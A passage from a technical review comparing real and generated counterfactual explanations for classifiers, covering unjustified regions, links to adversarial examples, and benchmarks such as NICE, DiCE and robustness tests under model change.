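| Criminal recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94–98% |

(The iris average looks too low. The second experiment includes iris flowers with a share above 25%, and a single one among the 45 or fewer test flowers would lift the average above 0.5%. It may be a fraction printed as a percentage.)

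Generated counterfactuals fall in unjustified regions much less often than the first column suggests. On the recidivism data, 81% of queries had such a region nearby, but no generator produced a counterfactual in one for more than 6% of the high-risk queries. The worst results were on the iris data, where two of the generators failed this way for 37% of the high-risk queries.

Growing Spheres searches for the closest counterfactual, HCLS for the one with the highest confidence within a maximum distance, and LORE for the one with the fewest changed features. Growing Spheres never did better than either of the others. Laugel and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual farther from the query is more likely to avoid unjustified regions. In a follow-up, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (2019), they found that generators can reduce the risk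 by producing explanations that are less local, and that the risk depends heavily on the learning algorithm. The added distance is a drawback for generated counterfactuals, because the closest one gives the most exact information about the boundary.

An unjustified counterfactual describes the model correctly, since the classifier does give it the other label. A developer might find it useful to know about such a region. But it is a poor guide to the data, and a rejected applicant who aimed for it would depend on a quirk that might disappear when the bank retrains the classifier.

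Some classifiers have no unjustified regions by design. Logistic regression divides the space with a single flat boundary, so each side is one connected region. In a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, the straight line from any point to its nearest training case stays within the region closest to that case. Random forests form regions from many overlapping boxes, which makes isolated pockets more likely, and four of the five rows in the table come from forests. The datasets are also small, with few features. The test needs enough random points to fill the ball densely, which soon becomes impossible as features are added, and Laugel and colleagues left high-dimensional data to later work.

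The real example also passes this test by definition, because a correctly classified training case is joined to itself by a path of length zero. The results show how often generated counterfactuals fail the test, but not whether passing it matters to a reader. Laugel and colleagues think it does, and recommend using training cases until better methods exist, although the people who explain a classifier don't always have access to its training data.

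### Connection, distance and overfitting

A counterfactual can be connected to the training data but still lie far from it. In a workshop paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), Laugel and colleagues therefore add a measure of distance. They take the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified training case of the same class, then divide it by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. A value near 1 means the counterfactual is about as close to the data as a real case is. On a two-feature version of the iris data, HCLS produced counterfactuals with values of at most 3 for 86.7% of the test flowers, but about 14 for some others.

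In the same paper, they made a support vector machine penalise training errors more heavily, which lets the boundary bend around individual cases. Its test accuracy was 73%, against 80% with the default setting, and 17.8% of the counterfactuals had no connection to a real case. This looks like an effect of overfitting, where a model fits the peculiarities of the training cases at the expense of accuracy on new ones. But one small dataset is not enough to confirm this, and the main paper calls the link between connection and overfitting "not obvious".

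Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, studied how likely a random change of limited size is to alter a model's prediction on a training case. They argue that this probability tends to rise as the model overfits, because the decision boundary then passes closer to the average training case, and their experiments support this. They set plausibility aside, so it remains open whether overfitting also creates unjustified regions. Their result means that a generated counterfactual can move closer to the query just because the model was trained for too long.

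### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments in which adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to fool a classifier, seemed to count as justified. If so, a counterfactual can be connected to real cases without showing a meaningful difference.

Wachter and colleagues noted that much the same search produces both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat the two procedures as formally equivalent. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove that for a linear score, Wachter's method and two well-known adversarial attacks return exactly the same case under certain settings.

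The previous section described an applicant whose closest counterfactual had 3 more units of income and 1 more of job tenure. If the classifier's score is three times income plus tenure minus a constant, and the bank approves scores of zero or higher, then an applicant who scores −10 needs 10 more points. DeepFool, one of the two attacks, divides those 10 points by the sum of the squared weights, 3² + 1² = 10. It then multiplies the result, 1, by each weight, which adds 3 units of income and 1 of tenure. Wachter's method gives the same answer with a target score of zero and the right value of $\lambda$.

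Pawelczyk and colleagues used real data about incomes and criminal defendants to compare how counterfactual methods and attacks ranked features by how much they changed them. The rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 for a counterfactual method and an attack of the same type, where 1 means an identical order. Across types it was as low as 0.63. One type uses a generative model, a program that has learned to produce realistic cases, to keep the search close to the data. Attackers can use a generative model in the same way, so its use did not distinguish explanations from attacks.

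In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) identifies two differences between them: an adversarial example must be misclassified, and it can be somewhat further from the original input than a counterfactual, which should be as close as possible. Suppose a rejected loan applicant is approved after claiming to own two more pets than she does. Her finances haven't changed, so if the rejection was correct, the approval is a mistake. If the counterfactual instead gives her a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan, the altered applicant may really be a better risk.

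Whether a contrast reflects the world or a weakness of the classifier depends on the true label of the altered case, which nobody has recorded. A person can usually judge an altered image by looking at it, but no one can observe whether an imaginary loan applicant would repay. A real contrasting example has the advantage of a recorded label, which one can compare with the classifier's prediction, though the label may be wrong.

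### How far apart real images are

Researchers have long used the distance between real cases of different classes as a benchmark for adversarial examples. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared the average size of the smallest change that fools a classifier with the average change needed to turn a training case into one of the opposite class. They call a classifier non-robust if the first average is much smaller than the second.

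Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, made such a comparison for four image datasets, using the attack sizes usual at the time. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.031 therefore changes each value by at most about 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

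| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

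The distance between the closest differently labelled training images is 3 times the attack size on SVHN, about 7 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 36 times on Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues excluded a few exceptions from these figures. In SVHN, the exceptions were two copies of one picture with different labels and one very noisy image, out of 73,257 files.

None of the remaining real images could therefore count as an adversarial version of another. But where an attack of the usual size succeeds, the decision boundary is much closer to the image than its nearest unlike neighbour is, so the neighbour's distance in pixel space is a poor guide to where the boundary lies.

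The data do not require the boundary to be so close. Yang and colleagues prove that if any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both accurate and immune to changes smaller than $r$. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An image changed by less than $r$ is less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. Yang and colleagues also trained three ordinary networks to show that such networks can come close to this, though they acknowledge that training with access to the test images was an unfair advantage. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, these networks kept at least 99.9% accuracy under attack.

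Ordinary networks therefore have nearby counterfactuals because of how they are trained, and a real contrasting image cannot reveal this weakness. Wide separation also does not mean that classification by neighbours would work well. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can satisfy the separation condition and still be closer to an image of another class than to any of its own. Pixel distance is also a crude measure of likeness, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many values a great deal.

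### Boundary distance and local support

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied the question in embeddings rather than pixels in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*. They used existing encoders, which are networks that turn images or texts into embeddings, and trained a linear classifier, called a head, on top of each without changing the encoder. They then ran the same search on every model. The search starts from a query's embedding and takes small steps, within a fixed radius, to raise the score of the second-most-likely class. It stops when the predicted label changes or it runs out of steps. A failed search doesn't prove that the radius contained no counterfactual.

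For each dataset, they compared the two encoders whose accuracies were closest:

| Data | Encoders | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | Difference in successful searches (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ResNet50, ViT | 1 | 65 |
| Artificial shapes | ResNet50, ViT | 1 | 53 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50, ViT | 1 | 27 |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 | 19 |
| Film posters with plot summaries | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 | 15 |

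These differences are hard to interpret because the radius was the same for both encoders. If one encoder spreads its embeddings over a larger range, the same radius is a smaller change relative to that range, and fewer searches will succeed.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the head from different random starting points. With BERT on film reviews, the heads had equal accuracy to two decimal places, but their success rates differed by up to 33 percentage points. The largest range in success rates was 59 points, for a combined image and text encoder on the film posters, where accuracies differed by at most 2 points. The smallest was 6 points, for ViT on chest X-rays.

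All heads on one encoder share the same embeddings, so heads that agree on the query's label also have the same nearest unlike neighbour by recorded label. The generated counterfactual, however, can exist with one random start and not with another, as the one-feature loan example would suggest.

Gemou and colleagues measured local support as the distance from an embedding to its 20th-nearest real example of the target class. They estimated the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the two highest class scores by how steeply that gap changes. On held-out examples, this boundary distance predicted the search's success much better than the model's accuracy did, and adding local support improved the prediction further.

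Gemou and colleagues also separated label changes that ended near real examples of the target class, and so were supported by data, from those that did not. They conclude that success depends on reaching supported regions, because models with more successful searches also had more supported label changes. But the same pattern would appear if nearly all label changes ended near real examples anyway, and unsupported counterfactuals would then be a minor problem in these embeddings.

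A small demonstration tested a search with an added term that pulls it towards real examples of the target class. For one handwritten 8, the ordinary search failed and ended at a distance of 11.32 from examples of the digit 3. The modified search changed the label to 3 and ended at a distance of 6.06. The step size and radius were also rescaled, so the added term may not account for the whole improvement.

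A point in the embedding space cannot be viewed as an image, so Gemou and colleagues showed what the search had found by retrieving the nearest real training image of the target class. They warned that this image is not itself the counterfactual. Their generated explanation thus relied on a real example to make it visible. The study covers only linear heads on fixed encoders, and a change to an embedding that alters the label may not correspond to any sensible image or text.

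### Generators that stay close to the data

*FACE*, the algorithm of Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), always returns a real case as its counterfactual. They argue that the closest counterfactual may lie in a region with hardly any data, and that even a plausible one may be out of reach. For example, an applicant without qualifications who is told to double his salary may first have to acquire new skills.

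FACE links any two training cases that are close enough. Each link has a weight, which is its length multiplied by a number that grows as the data around its midpoint get sparser. In the experiments this number is $-\log \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is an estimate of the density between 0 and 1. A direct link of length 1.5 through a region with density 0.1 has a weight of about 3.5, while a detour made of two links of length 1 through regions with density 0.5 has a lower total weight, about 1.4. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight to a training case that the classifier assigns to the wanted class with enough confidence and that has enough data around it. Users can delete links that require impossible changes, such as growing younger.

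FACE avoids an invented endpoint only because it selects a real case, where other generators would construct one. The endpoint is a contrastive training example chosen by a different distance, and it may be farther from the query than the nearest unlike neighbour. FACE selects it by its predicted label without checking the recorded one, so the classifier may have misclassified it. The route to the endpoint also consists of different people. Having a real person at every stage makes the route more believable, but does not show that any one person has followed it.

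The evidence for FACE is thin. Poyiadzi and colleagues tried it on an artificial dataset and on two images of a handwritten zero, which it turned into an eight by way of other zeros. On the artificial data, it produced no counterfactual under strict settings, a good one under looser settings, and a bad one when the settings were loosened further.

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) change the classifier instead of the search for counterfactuals. During training, they repeatedly generate counterfactuals for some of the training cases and pair each with a real case of the target class. They then adjust the weights to raise the real case's score for that class and lower the counterfactual's. Once the counterfactuals resemble real cases, the two adjustments roughly cancel. They also use unfinished counterfactuals that are still very close to the original case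 as adversarial examples, which the classifier must learn to label correctly.

They compared the result with an ordinarily trained network on nine datasets. The average distance from a counterfactual to the real cases of its class fell by 59% on artificial data shaped like concentric circles, by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets, and by 6% on MNIST. It did not change significantly on the fourth tabular dataset, which contains census data with many categories. A second measure, which compares the counterfactuals with the real cases as whole distributions, improved by 25% to 63% on the four tabular datasets, but the MNIST result was too noisy to interpret.

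The first measure has a weakness when a class forms a ring, because the empty centre then has a smaller average distance to the class than any point on the ring. The second measure does not have this problem, and it improved by 94% on the concentric circles, so that gain is probably real. But neither measure tests for a path to a correctly classified training case. The main results also come from the generator that Altmeyer and colleagues used during training, which may favour the new models.

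Plausibility and ease of change did not always improve together. When Altmeyer and colleagues held age fixed, the change required for a new prediction became 66% smaller on one credit dataset and 18% larger on another. They also found the new models more robust to attack. Counterfactual training narrows the gap, but only modestly on real data. A classifier already in use must also be retrained before the method can help explain it.

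Image generators now mostly rely on diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise step by step. *FiRe* (2026) describes DiME as using the classifier to steer these steps towards the target class. ACE starts with an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model to turn the resulting change into one that people can recognise. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) explains that adding noise and removing it again tends to filter out changes that would merely fool the classifier. *DocVCE* (2025), which applies diffusion-based counterfactuals to document images, describes another method that compares gradients to remove the adversarial ones.

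Recent work has made the changes smaller and better targeted. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to restrict changes to the relevant parts of the image. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) object in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that earlier methods need a classifier that works reliably on noisy images. Their model switches recognisable concepts on and off instead. On photographs of celebrities' faces, it changed the prediction at least as often as the methods they compared it with, and its images stayed closer to the originals.

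These methods largely remove the visible defects that made Wachter and colleagues doubt counterfactuals for images. But if a classifier responds to patterns that people cannot see, filtering out those patterns hides that fact. Altmeyer and colleagues similarly note that one can generate plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones. The realism comes from the diffusion model, which may have learned from different images than the classifier did, so a realistic counterfactual is weak evidence that the classifier's own training data support the new label.

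*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* notes that evaluations have concentrated on image quality and on how small the change is, neither of which shows whether a counterfactual rests on training data. An image can do well on both and still lie in a region that no path connects to a correctly classified training image. Laugel's test could detect this in principle, but it requires filling a ball with random images, and nobody can generate enough of them in a space of many thousands of pixel values.

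## Dataset counts and benchmarks on tabular data

Most large comparisons of real and generated cases use tables with a few dozen columns, which are much easier to work with than images. Researchers score the cases for proximity, sparsity, plausibility and similar properties. These scores can be relevant to what an example tells someone about the data, the model, or what to change, but they do not measure whether the example improves a person's judgement.

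### How often a sparse real contrast exists

A real training example can serve as a good contrast only if the dataset contains a suitable one. Keane and Smyth call a contrast good if it differs from the query in at most two features. In 20 datasets common in case-based reasoning research, they compared each case with the cases that have a different label and counted the features that differed. In 17 of the datasets, pairs with at most two differences made up 0% of the pairs compared, after rounding. The share was 0.3% for the iris dataset and for a dataset of votes in the US Congress, and 1.5% for the blood-alcohol dataset.

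This count treats measured values as different even when they are nearly equal. Two radar signals described by 34 decimal numbers will hardly ever share 32 of them, whatever their labels. Keane and Smyth did not count the differences between cases with the same label, so their table cannot show whether sparse contrasts are rarer than equally sparse pairs with the same label.

A share of all pairs also understates how often a query has a good contrast, because each query needs only one. The Congress data have 435 members and about 44,800 pairs from opposite parties, so 0.3% is about 130 pairs. If no member appears in more than one of those pairs, about 260 members have a good contrast, which is more than half. If the same members appear repeatedly, the number could be as low as two dozen.

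Keane and Smyth also report the share of cases that have at least one good contrast, this time treating nearly equal values as equal. In the Abalone shellfish data, just over 20% of the 4,177 cases have one. One pair for each of these cases would be about 840 of the dataset's 15.6 million pairs, or 0.005%, which rounds to zero. The share of cases is 4% in a liver disease dataset and averages about 11% across five datasets. Good real contrasts therefore exist in datasets that seem to have none, but for nearly nine queries in ten, the best real contrast still differs in three or more features.

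### Borrowing a difference from a known pair

Keane and Smyth's remedy is their hybrid method, which uses the few good pairs as patterns. Suppose a bank has records of two customers who match in everything except the sum they requested. It refused the one who asked for £12,000 and approved the one who asked for £9,000. A new applicant, who resembles the refused customer, asks for £11,500, and the classifier refuses. The method then has four steps:

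1. Find the good pair whose refused member is most similar to the applicant.
2. Copy the applicant's details, but replace the features that differ within the pair with the approved member's values. Here this gives the same applicant with a request for £9,000.
3. Run the classifier on this artificial case. If it approves, the case is the explanation.
4. If it refuses, try the sums that other approved customers requested, starting with the customer most similar to the applicant, until the classifier approves or there are no customers left.

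Only one or two features change, so the result is always sparse. To test the method, Keane and Smyth set aside a tenth of the cases at a time as queries and collected the good pairs from the rest. Coverage, the share of queries with a good counterfactual, rose from about 11% with real cases alone to just over 40% after the third step and just under 94% after the fourth. In a dataset of 6,400 wines, only 6% of the cases had a good real contrast, but 559 patterns could explain almost 90%.

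Counterfactuals generated in the third step were on average only about 1.2 times as far from the query as good real contrasts, and those from the fourth step about 1.1 times as far. When both steps produced a counterfactual and Keane and Smyth kept the closer one, the average distance was smaller than that of the real contrasts in all five datasets.

However, the 94% figure is for hybrid counterfactuals, which only the classifier has labelled. Keane and Smyth expect such combinations to be plausible but did not measure this.

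Coverage was also much lower in a larger test. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022, *NICE*) implemented the method themselves and ran it on 40 datasets. The method found a counterfactual for 63% of queries when the classifier was a neural network and 48% when it was a random forest.

### How NICE builds a hybrid

Brughmans and colleagues' own algorithm, NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations), always finds a counterfactual because it does not limit the number of changes. Its distance measure adds up the differences in each feature. For a number, this is the difference divided by the feature's range in the data, and for a category it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. The algorithm works as follows:

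1. Find the nearest training case that the classifier correctly assigns to the other class. This neighbour is unlike the query by both its recorded and its predicted label.
2. List the features in which the neighbour and the query differ.
3. For each listed feature, make a copy of the query in which only that feature has the neighbour's value, and run the classifier on every copy.
4. Keep the copy with the highest reward. If its predicted label has changed, stop. Otherwise, take the feature off the list and repeat the third step, starting from this copy.

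NICE's search always finds a counterfactual, because copying every differing feature from the neighbour reproduces the neighbour itself. With ten differing features, the search needs at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 runs of the classifier. DisCERN, a similar algorithm by Wijekoon and colleagues, ranks the features only once, at the start, whereas NICE compares them again after every change.

NICE has four versions. The plain version stops after the first step and returns the real neighbour. The other three use different rewards. The sparsity version rewards a copy for how far it moves the classifier's score towards the other class. The proximity version divides this movement by the distance the change adds. The plausibility version instead multiplies the movement by the drop in the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a case into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder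 usually reconstructs unfamiliar cases badly, so a low error suggests that a case resembles the training data. As printed, the plausibility formula also gives a positive reward to a change that makes both the score and the error worse, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

Brughmans and colleagues illustrate the versions with a divorced saleswoman from US census data, whom the classifier puts below an income of $50,000. The features missing from this table are the same in every column:

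| Feature | Query | Real neighbour | Sparsity and proximity versions | Plausibility version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | $0 | $5,178 | $5,178 | $5,178 |
| Age | 52 | 54 | 52 | 54 |
| Hours worked per week | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

A reader who saw only the real neighbour might conclude that shorter hours or greater age contributed to the different prediction. The sparsity version shows that the capital gain alone is enough to change this classifier's prediction, so the hybrid is more informative about the model here. It does not locate the decision boundary, because NICE copies the neighbour's whole $5,178 gain and a smaller one might have been enough.

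### Ten methods on 40 datasets

Brughmans and colleagues benchmarked ten methods on datasets with two classes and at least 500 cases. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each dataset and used every method to explain 200 test cases per classifier, for 160,000 attempts in all. For each test case, they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 10.

The What-If Tool also returns the nearest real case with a different prediction, but does not check that case's recorded label. DiCE generates several varied counterfactuals at once, and CFproto guides its search towards a typical case of the target class. In the table, coverage and ranks are for the neural network. The last two columns show how often one classifier also gave the new label to an explanation of the other.

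| Method | Kind of case | Coverage | Proximity rank | Plausibility rank | Network's explanations valid for the forest | Forest's explanations valid for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, plain | Real | 100% | 5.10 | 3.10 | 94.3% | 80.9% |
| What-If Tool | Real | 100% | 5.34 | 3.11 | 85.6% | 78.7% |
| NICE, proximity | Hybrid | 100% | 1.72 | 4.15 | 68.7% | 62.8% |
| NICE, plausibility | Hybrid | 100% | 3.48 | 3.27 | 81.3% | 69.6% |
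| Keane and Smyth's method | Hybrid | 62.7% | 5.34 | 6.66 | 43.4% | 40.4% |
| DiCE | Generated | 70.1% | 4.85 | 6.61 | 54.9% | 76.0% |
| CFproto | Generated | 76.7% | 4.08 | 5.86 | 43.5% | 44.7% |

The real neighbours rank best on plausibility but far behind the proximity version of NICE on proximity. Finding them took only a few milliseconds, while DiCE took about two minutes per explanation. The speed comparison puts DiCE at a disadvantage, because Brughmans and colleagues treated every classifier as a black box, so DiCE could not use the gradients that would have sped it up.

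A method received the worst rank for any test case where it found no counterfactual. This lowers DiCE and CFproto in the table for a reason unrelated to proximity or plausibility. Five of the ten methods always return something, so a missing explanation must rank between 6th and 10th. For the cases DiCE did explain, its average rank was therefore roughly between 2.7 and 4.4 for proximity and between 5.2 and 6.9 for plausibility. The real neighbour still leads in plausibility, but its disadvantage in proximity is larger than it appears in the table.

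### Why plausibility scores favour real cases

The plausibility ranks come from the error of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the training cases, and the real neighbour is one of those cases. Brughmans and colleagues also score each counterfactual by its average distance to the five nearest training cases. With the neural network, the real neighbour's average rank on this score was 1.92 and DiCE's was 6.92. This score also favours the real neighbour, because a training case is at distance zero from itself and the score is calculated from the training cases around it.

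The result is close to circular. Brughmans and colleagues call the real neighbour plausible by definition. *ElliCE* (2026), whose method can take its counterfactuals from the data, likewise attributes their good scores to their lying among the data by construction. Such scores are useful for comparing generators with each other, but they cannot confirm Keane and Smyth's argument that real cases are more plausible, because that assumption is built into them. A fairer test would take the real neighbours from one half of the data and fit the score to the other half.

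The real neighbour's lead may disappear on IM1, a score that compares how well two autoencoders reconstruct a case, one for the target class and one for the query's original class. With random forests, the real neighbour had an average IM1 rank of 3.49 and DiCE had 4.14. But DiCE found no counterfactual for 36.7% of these queries and ranked 6th or worse on each of them. Its average rank on the remaining queries was therefore at most 3.1, which is probably better than the real neighbour's.

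A generated case can be more typical of the data than a real one. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative model that represents each class by several clusters. The method moves the query step by step towards the centre of a cluster in the target class, where the data are likely to be denser than around many real cases. In a comparison that included real neighbours, these generated cases had the best density-based plausibility scores, although they add no observations to the data.

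The plausibility rank of Keane and Smyth's method depends heavily on the scoring. It ranked worst of all ten methods in the table's benchmark, partly because it left many queries unexplained. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and estimated plausibility with a model of the data's density. They conclude that Keane and Smyth's method fits the data best, although its counterfactuals are much farther from the query. They did not include the plain nearest neighbour.

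### Does the explanation survive a change of model?

A bank may replace its classifier before a rejected applicant who has followed an explanation reapplies. Brughmans and colleagues tested explanations on a second model to examine this problem, and the real neighbours remained valid most often. Of the neighbours found for the neural network, 94.3% were also valid for the random forest, compared with 54.9% of DiCE's counterfactuals and 43.5% of CFproto's. When the random forest was the original model and the neural network the second, the neighbours' lead over DiCE was much smaller, at 80.9% to 76.0%.

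These percentages seem to exclude predictions for which no explanation was found. DiCE found a counterfactual for only 63.3% of the random forest's predictions, so it could not have reached 76.0% if the missing ones had counted as failures. Counting them would lower DiCE's result to roughly 48% for the random forest and 38% for the neural network. The real neighbour's figures would not change, so its advantage for an applicant who needs some explanation is larger than the published figures show.

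The test also favours real cases because the second model learned from the same training set, which included the real neighbour with the label the second model has to predict to pass the test. Random forests usually reproduce nearly all their training labels, so the forest was almost bound to predict that label. The table is consistent with this explanation. The What-If Tool's neighbours, which may carry the wrong recorded label, were valid for the forest less often, in 85.6% of cases. The plain version's figure was lower when the second model was a neural network, which often fits its training labels less closely. Brughmans and colleagues did not separate this effect from a real gain in robustness.

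The second model, a random forest, was not always good either. On the Hill_Valley dataset, it ranked a random pair of cases from different classes correctly only 55.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the neural network and 50% for guessing. If such a forest agrees about a training case, it may have memorised the label.

Even a fair test of this kind would not measure how informative an example is about the original model. In the one-feature loan example, the generated counterfactual failed after retraining because it matched the old threshold exactly. An example that remains valid under a different model is a safer guide to what to change, but it can be less informative about the model in use.

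In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) ran a more demanding test, comparing a plain nearest neighbour and Wachter's method with six methods designed to withstand model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, such as retraining from a new random start, resampling the training set, flipping some labels, or using a different number of layers. Each method produced one counterfactual per query for the original network, without access to the changed versions. Kostrzewa and Zięba then checked how many of the changed networks still gave that counterfactual the desired label.

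On breast-cancer data, the nearest neighbour was nearly as robust as the methods designed for robustness. On the other three datasets (diabetes, wine and credit), it was 12 to 18 percentage points less robust, although it was about as far from the query. Most of the changed networks were still trained largely on the same cases, but this overlap was not enough to make the neighbour as robust as those methods. In the loan example, the real customer stays on the same side of every threshold that fits all the recorded cases. Real classifiers rarely fit them all, and a small shift of the boundary can leave a customer close to it on the wrong side.

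The most robust method, RobX, also relies on real cases but selects them by a stability score. To score a candidate, it makes many small random changes to it, runs the classifier on the results, and subtracts the standard deviation of the wanted class's probability from the average. If the score is too low, RobX moves the candidate towards a nearby real case with a high enough score. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived each kind of change on every dataset. This robustness comes with greater distance. When Kostrzewa and Zięba raised the required score, the average distance on the credit data rose from 0.96 to 1.37, with no gain in robustness.

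They also reported failures separately, which changed the ranking of the methods. On the wine data, the ROAR-LIME method produced a counterfactual that was valid for the original network for only 72.8% of the requests, and 93.1% of those remained valid after the changes. Only 67.8% of the requests therefore led to a lasting explanation, fewer than with the plain nearest neighbour.

### Trade-offs in Guidotti's benchmark

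Guidotti's *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them* is the most favourable to real cases overall. He explained 100 predictions of a random forest and 100 of a neural network on each of four datasets about people, which covered income, credit and criminal recidivism. He concluded that methods which take whole cases or feature values from the data had the best trade-off between similarity, diversity and plausibility, though they were not outstanding in any single property. He recommends trying these methods first.

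This group includes hybrids, such as Guidotti's nearest-neighbour method, which can overwrite the features a person cannot change, such as age, with the query's own values and then check that the prediction is still different. The result may be a combination that no real person has. His version of Keane and Smyth's method also seems to lack their limit of two changes, since its three counterfactuals for one loan applicant change three, five and seven features. His conclusion therefore supports building explanations from real values more than showing unaltered real cases.

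Guidotti measured implausibility as the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest known case. A real case taken unchanged from the reference data scores zero, the best possible score. Wachter's method also did very well, although its loss has no term that favours closeness to the data, probably because a counterfactual close to the query is also close to the known cases around the query. The measure therefore partly rewards closeness to the query, and it would not detect a counterfactual in a nearby region that the data don't support.

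He found that less plausible counterfactuals were better at separating the classes. To test this, he took the known cases closest to the query from both predicted classes and gave each one the label of the nearest point among the query and its counterfactuals. The loan example shows why a more distant counterfactual helps. With the query at 0.50 and the generated counterfactual at 0.58, the dividing line is halfway between them, at 0.54, so the refused customer at 0.55 falls on the approved side. With the real customer at 0.61 as the counterfactual, the line moves to 0.555, and both known customers are on the correct side.

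A counterfactual just across the boundary thus tends to score well on Guidotti's implausibility measure and badly on his test of separation. This conflict may come largely from how he measured the two. The differences were also small, as most of the simpler methods he programmed himself, including the nearest neighbour, classified between 54% and 65% of the known cases correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. His version of Keane and Smyth's method balanced the two scores best among the methods in its group.

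The same method was also the least stable in that group. Guidotti measured instability as the average distance between the counterfactuals for each query and those for the most similar case with the same prediction. A bank would have trouble defending explanations that differ greatly between two nearly identical applicants. However, the average distance is also large when two applicants receive exactly the same set of five very different counterfactuals. Keane and Smyth's method produced some of the most varied sets in the benchmark, so part of its apparent instability may be diversity. A plain nearest-neighbour search always gives the same answer for the same query and data, which methods with random steps do not guarantee.

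### When some features have to stay fixed

Real cases have a further disadvantage as advice, because the bank can't edit them. *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of DiCE that retrieves real training cases with three generators, on census and credit data. For the census data, sex, race, marital status and country of origin had to stay the same. For the person closest to the dataset average, no real case with the other prediction met these requirements. For an unusual man who worked 70 hours a week, the search found five real cases, which differed from him in three to five features. A generator that samples changes at random needed to change only one or two.

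Yuan and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that generated cases are more often valid than real ones. On the census data, the real-case search and two of the three generators each succeeded for 76% of the queries, while the third generator succeeded for 96.5%. On the credit data, all four methods succeeded for every query.

Their average plausibility scores look wrong. They measured the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest case in the dataset, which should be zero for a real training case, but they report 8.000 for the census data and 13.000 for the credit data. These are exactly the numbers of categorical features in the two datasets, as if the program had counted every categorical feature as a mismatch. The same error may have inflated their averages for the number of changed features, so the individual examples are better evidence.

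Those examples are unsurprising. If half the approved customers share the applicant's sex and half of those also share her marital status, only a quarter remain, and the nearest of them may be much farther from the applicant. A generator can leave both features unchanged.

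## What contrasting neighbours show about a network's internal representation

A program can compare two loan records column by column, but photographs and sentences have no such columns. The same pixel position may show a cat's ear in one picture and a wall in another. The background also covers much of a typical picture, and the nearest picture in pixel space often has similar background colours but a different object. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) argue in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* that nearest-neighbour classification does poorly on raw photographs for this reason.

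Comparing raw text by shared words has a similar problem. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" share four words but have opposite meanings, while "I loved it" is close in meaning to the first but shares no words with either. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training documents by their relevance to a language model's output. A standard word-overlap search often seemed to retrieve documents because they had the same prompt template, even when the tasks were different.

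Researchers therefore usually search in an embedding, where the neighbours also depend on what the network has learned.

### How the search works

A search for the nearest unlike neighbour in an embedding has five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the trained network.
2. Run the network once on every training case, and store the resulting vectors with the recorded labels.
3. Normalise the vectors. For each dimension, subtract the average over the training set and divide by the standard deviation.
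4. Run the network on the query, note the predicted label, and normalise the query's vector with the same averages and standard deviations.
5. Return the closest stored case whose recorded label differs from the predicted label.

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) retrieved the training examples closest to an input in a text classifier's internal representation, whatever their labels.

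A small example shows how the nearest unlike neighbour can change. Suppose a network sorts photographs into sheep and goats. Each photograph has two scores between 0 and 1, one for how green the background is and one for how curled the horns are. The query scores 0.9 and 0.6, and the network predicts "sheep". The training set contains two goats. One stands on grass and has nearly straight horns (0.8 and 0.2), and the other stands on rock and has curlier horns (0.2 and 0.5).

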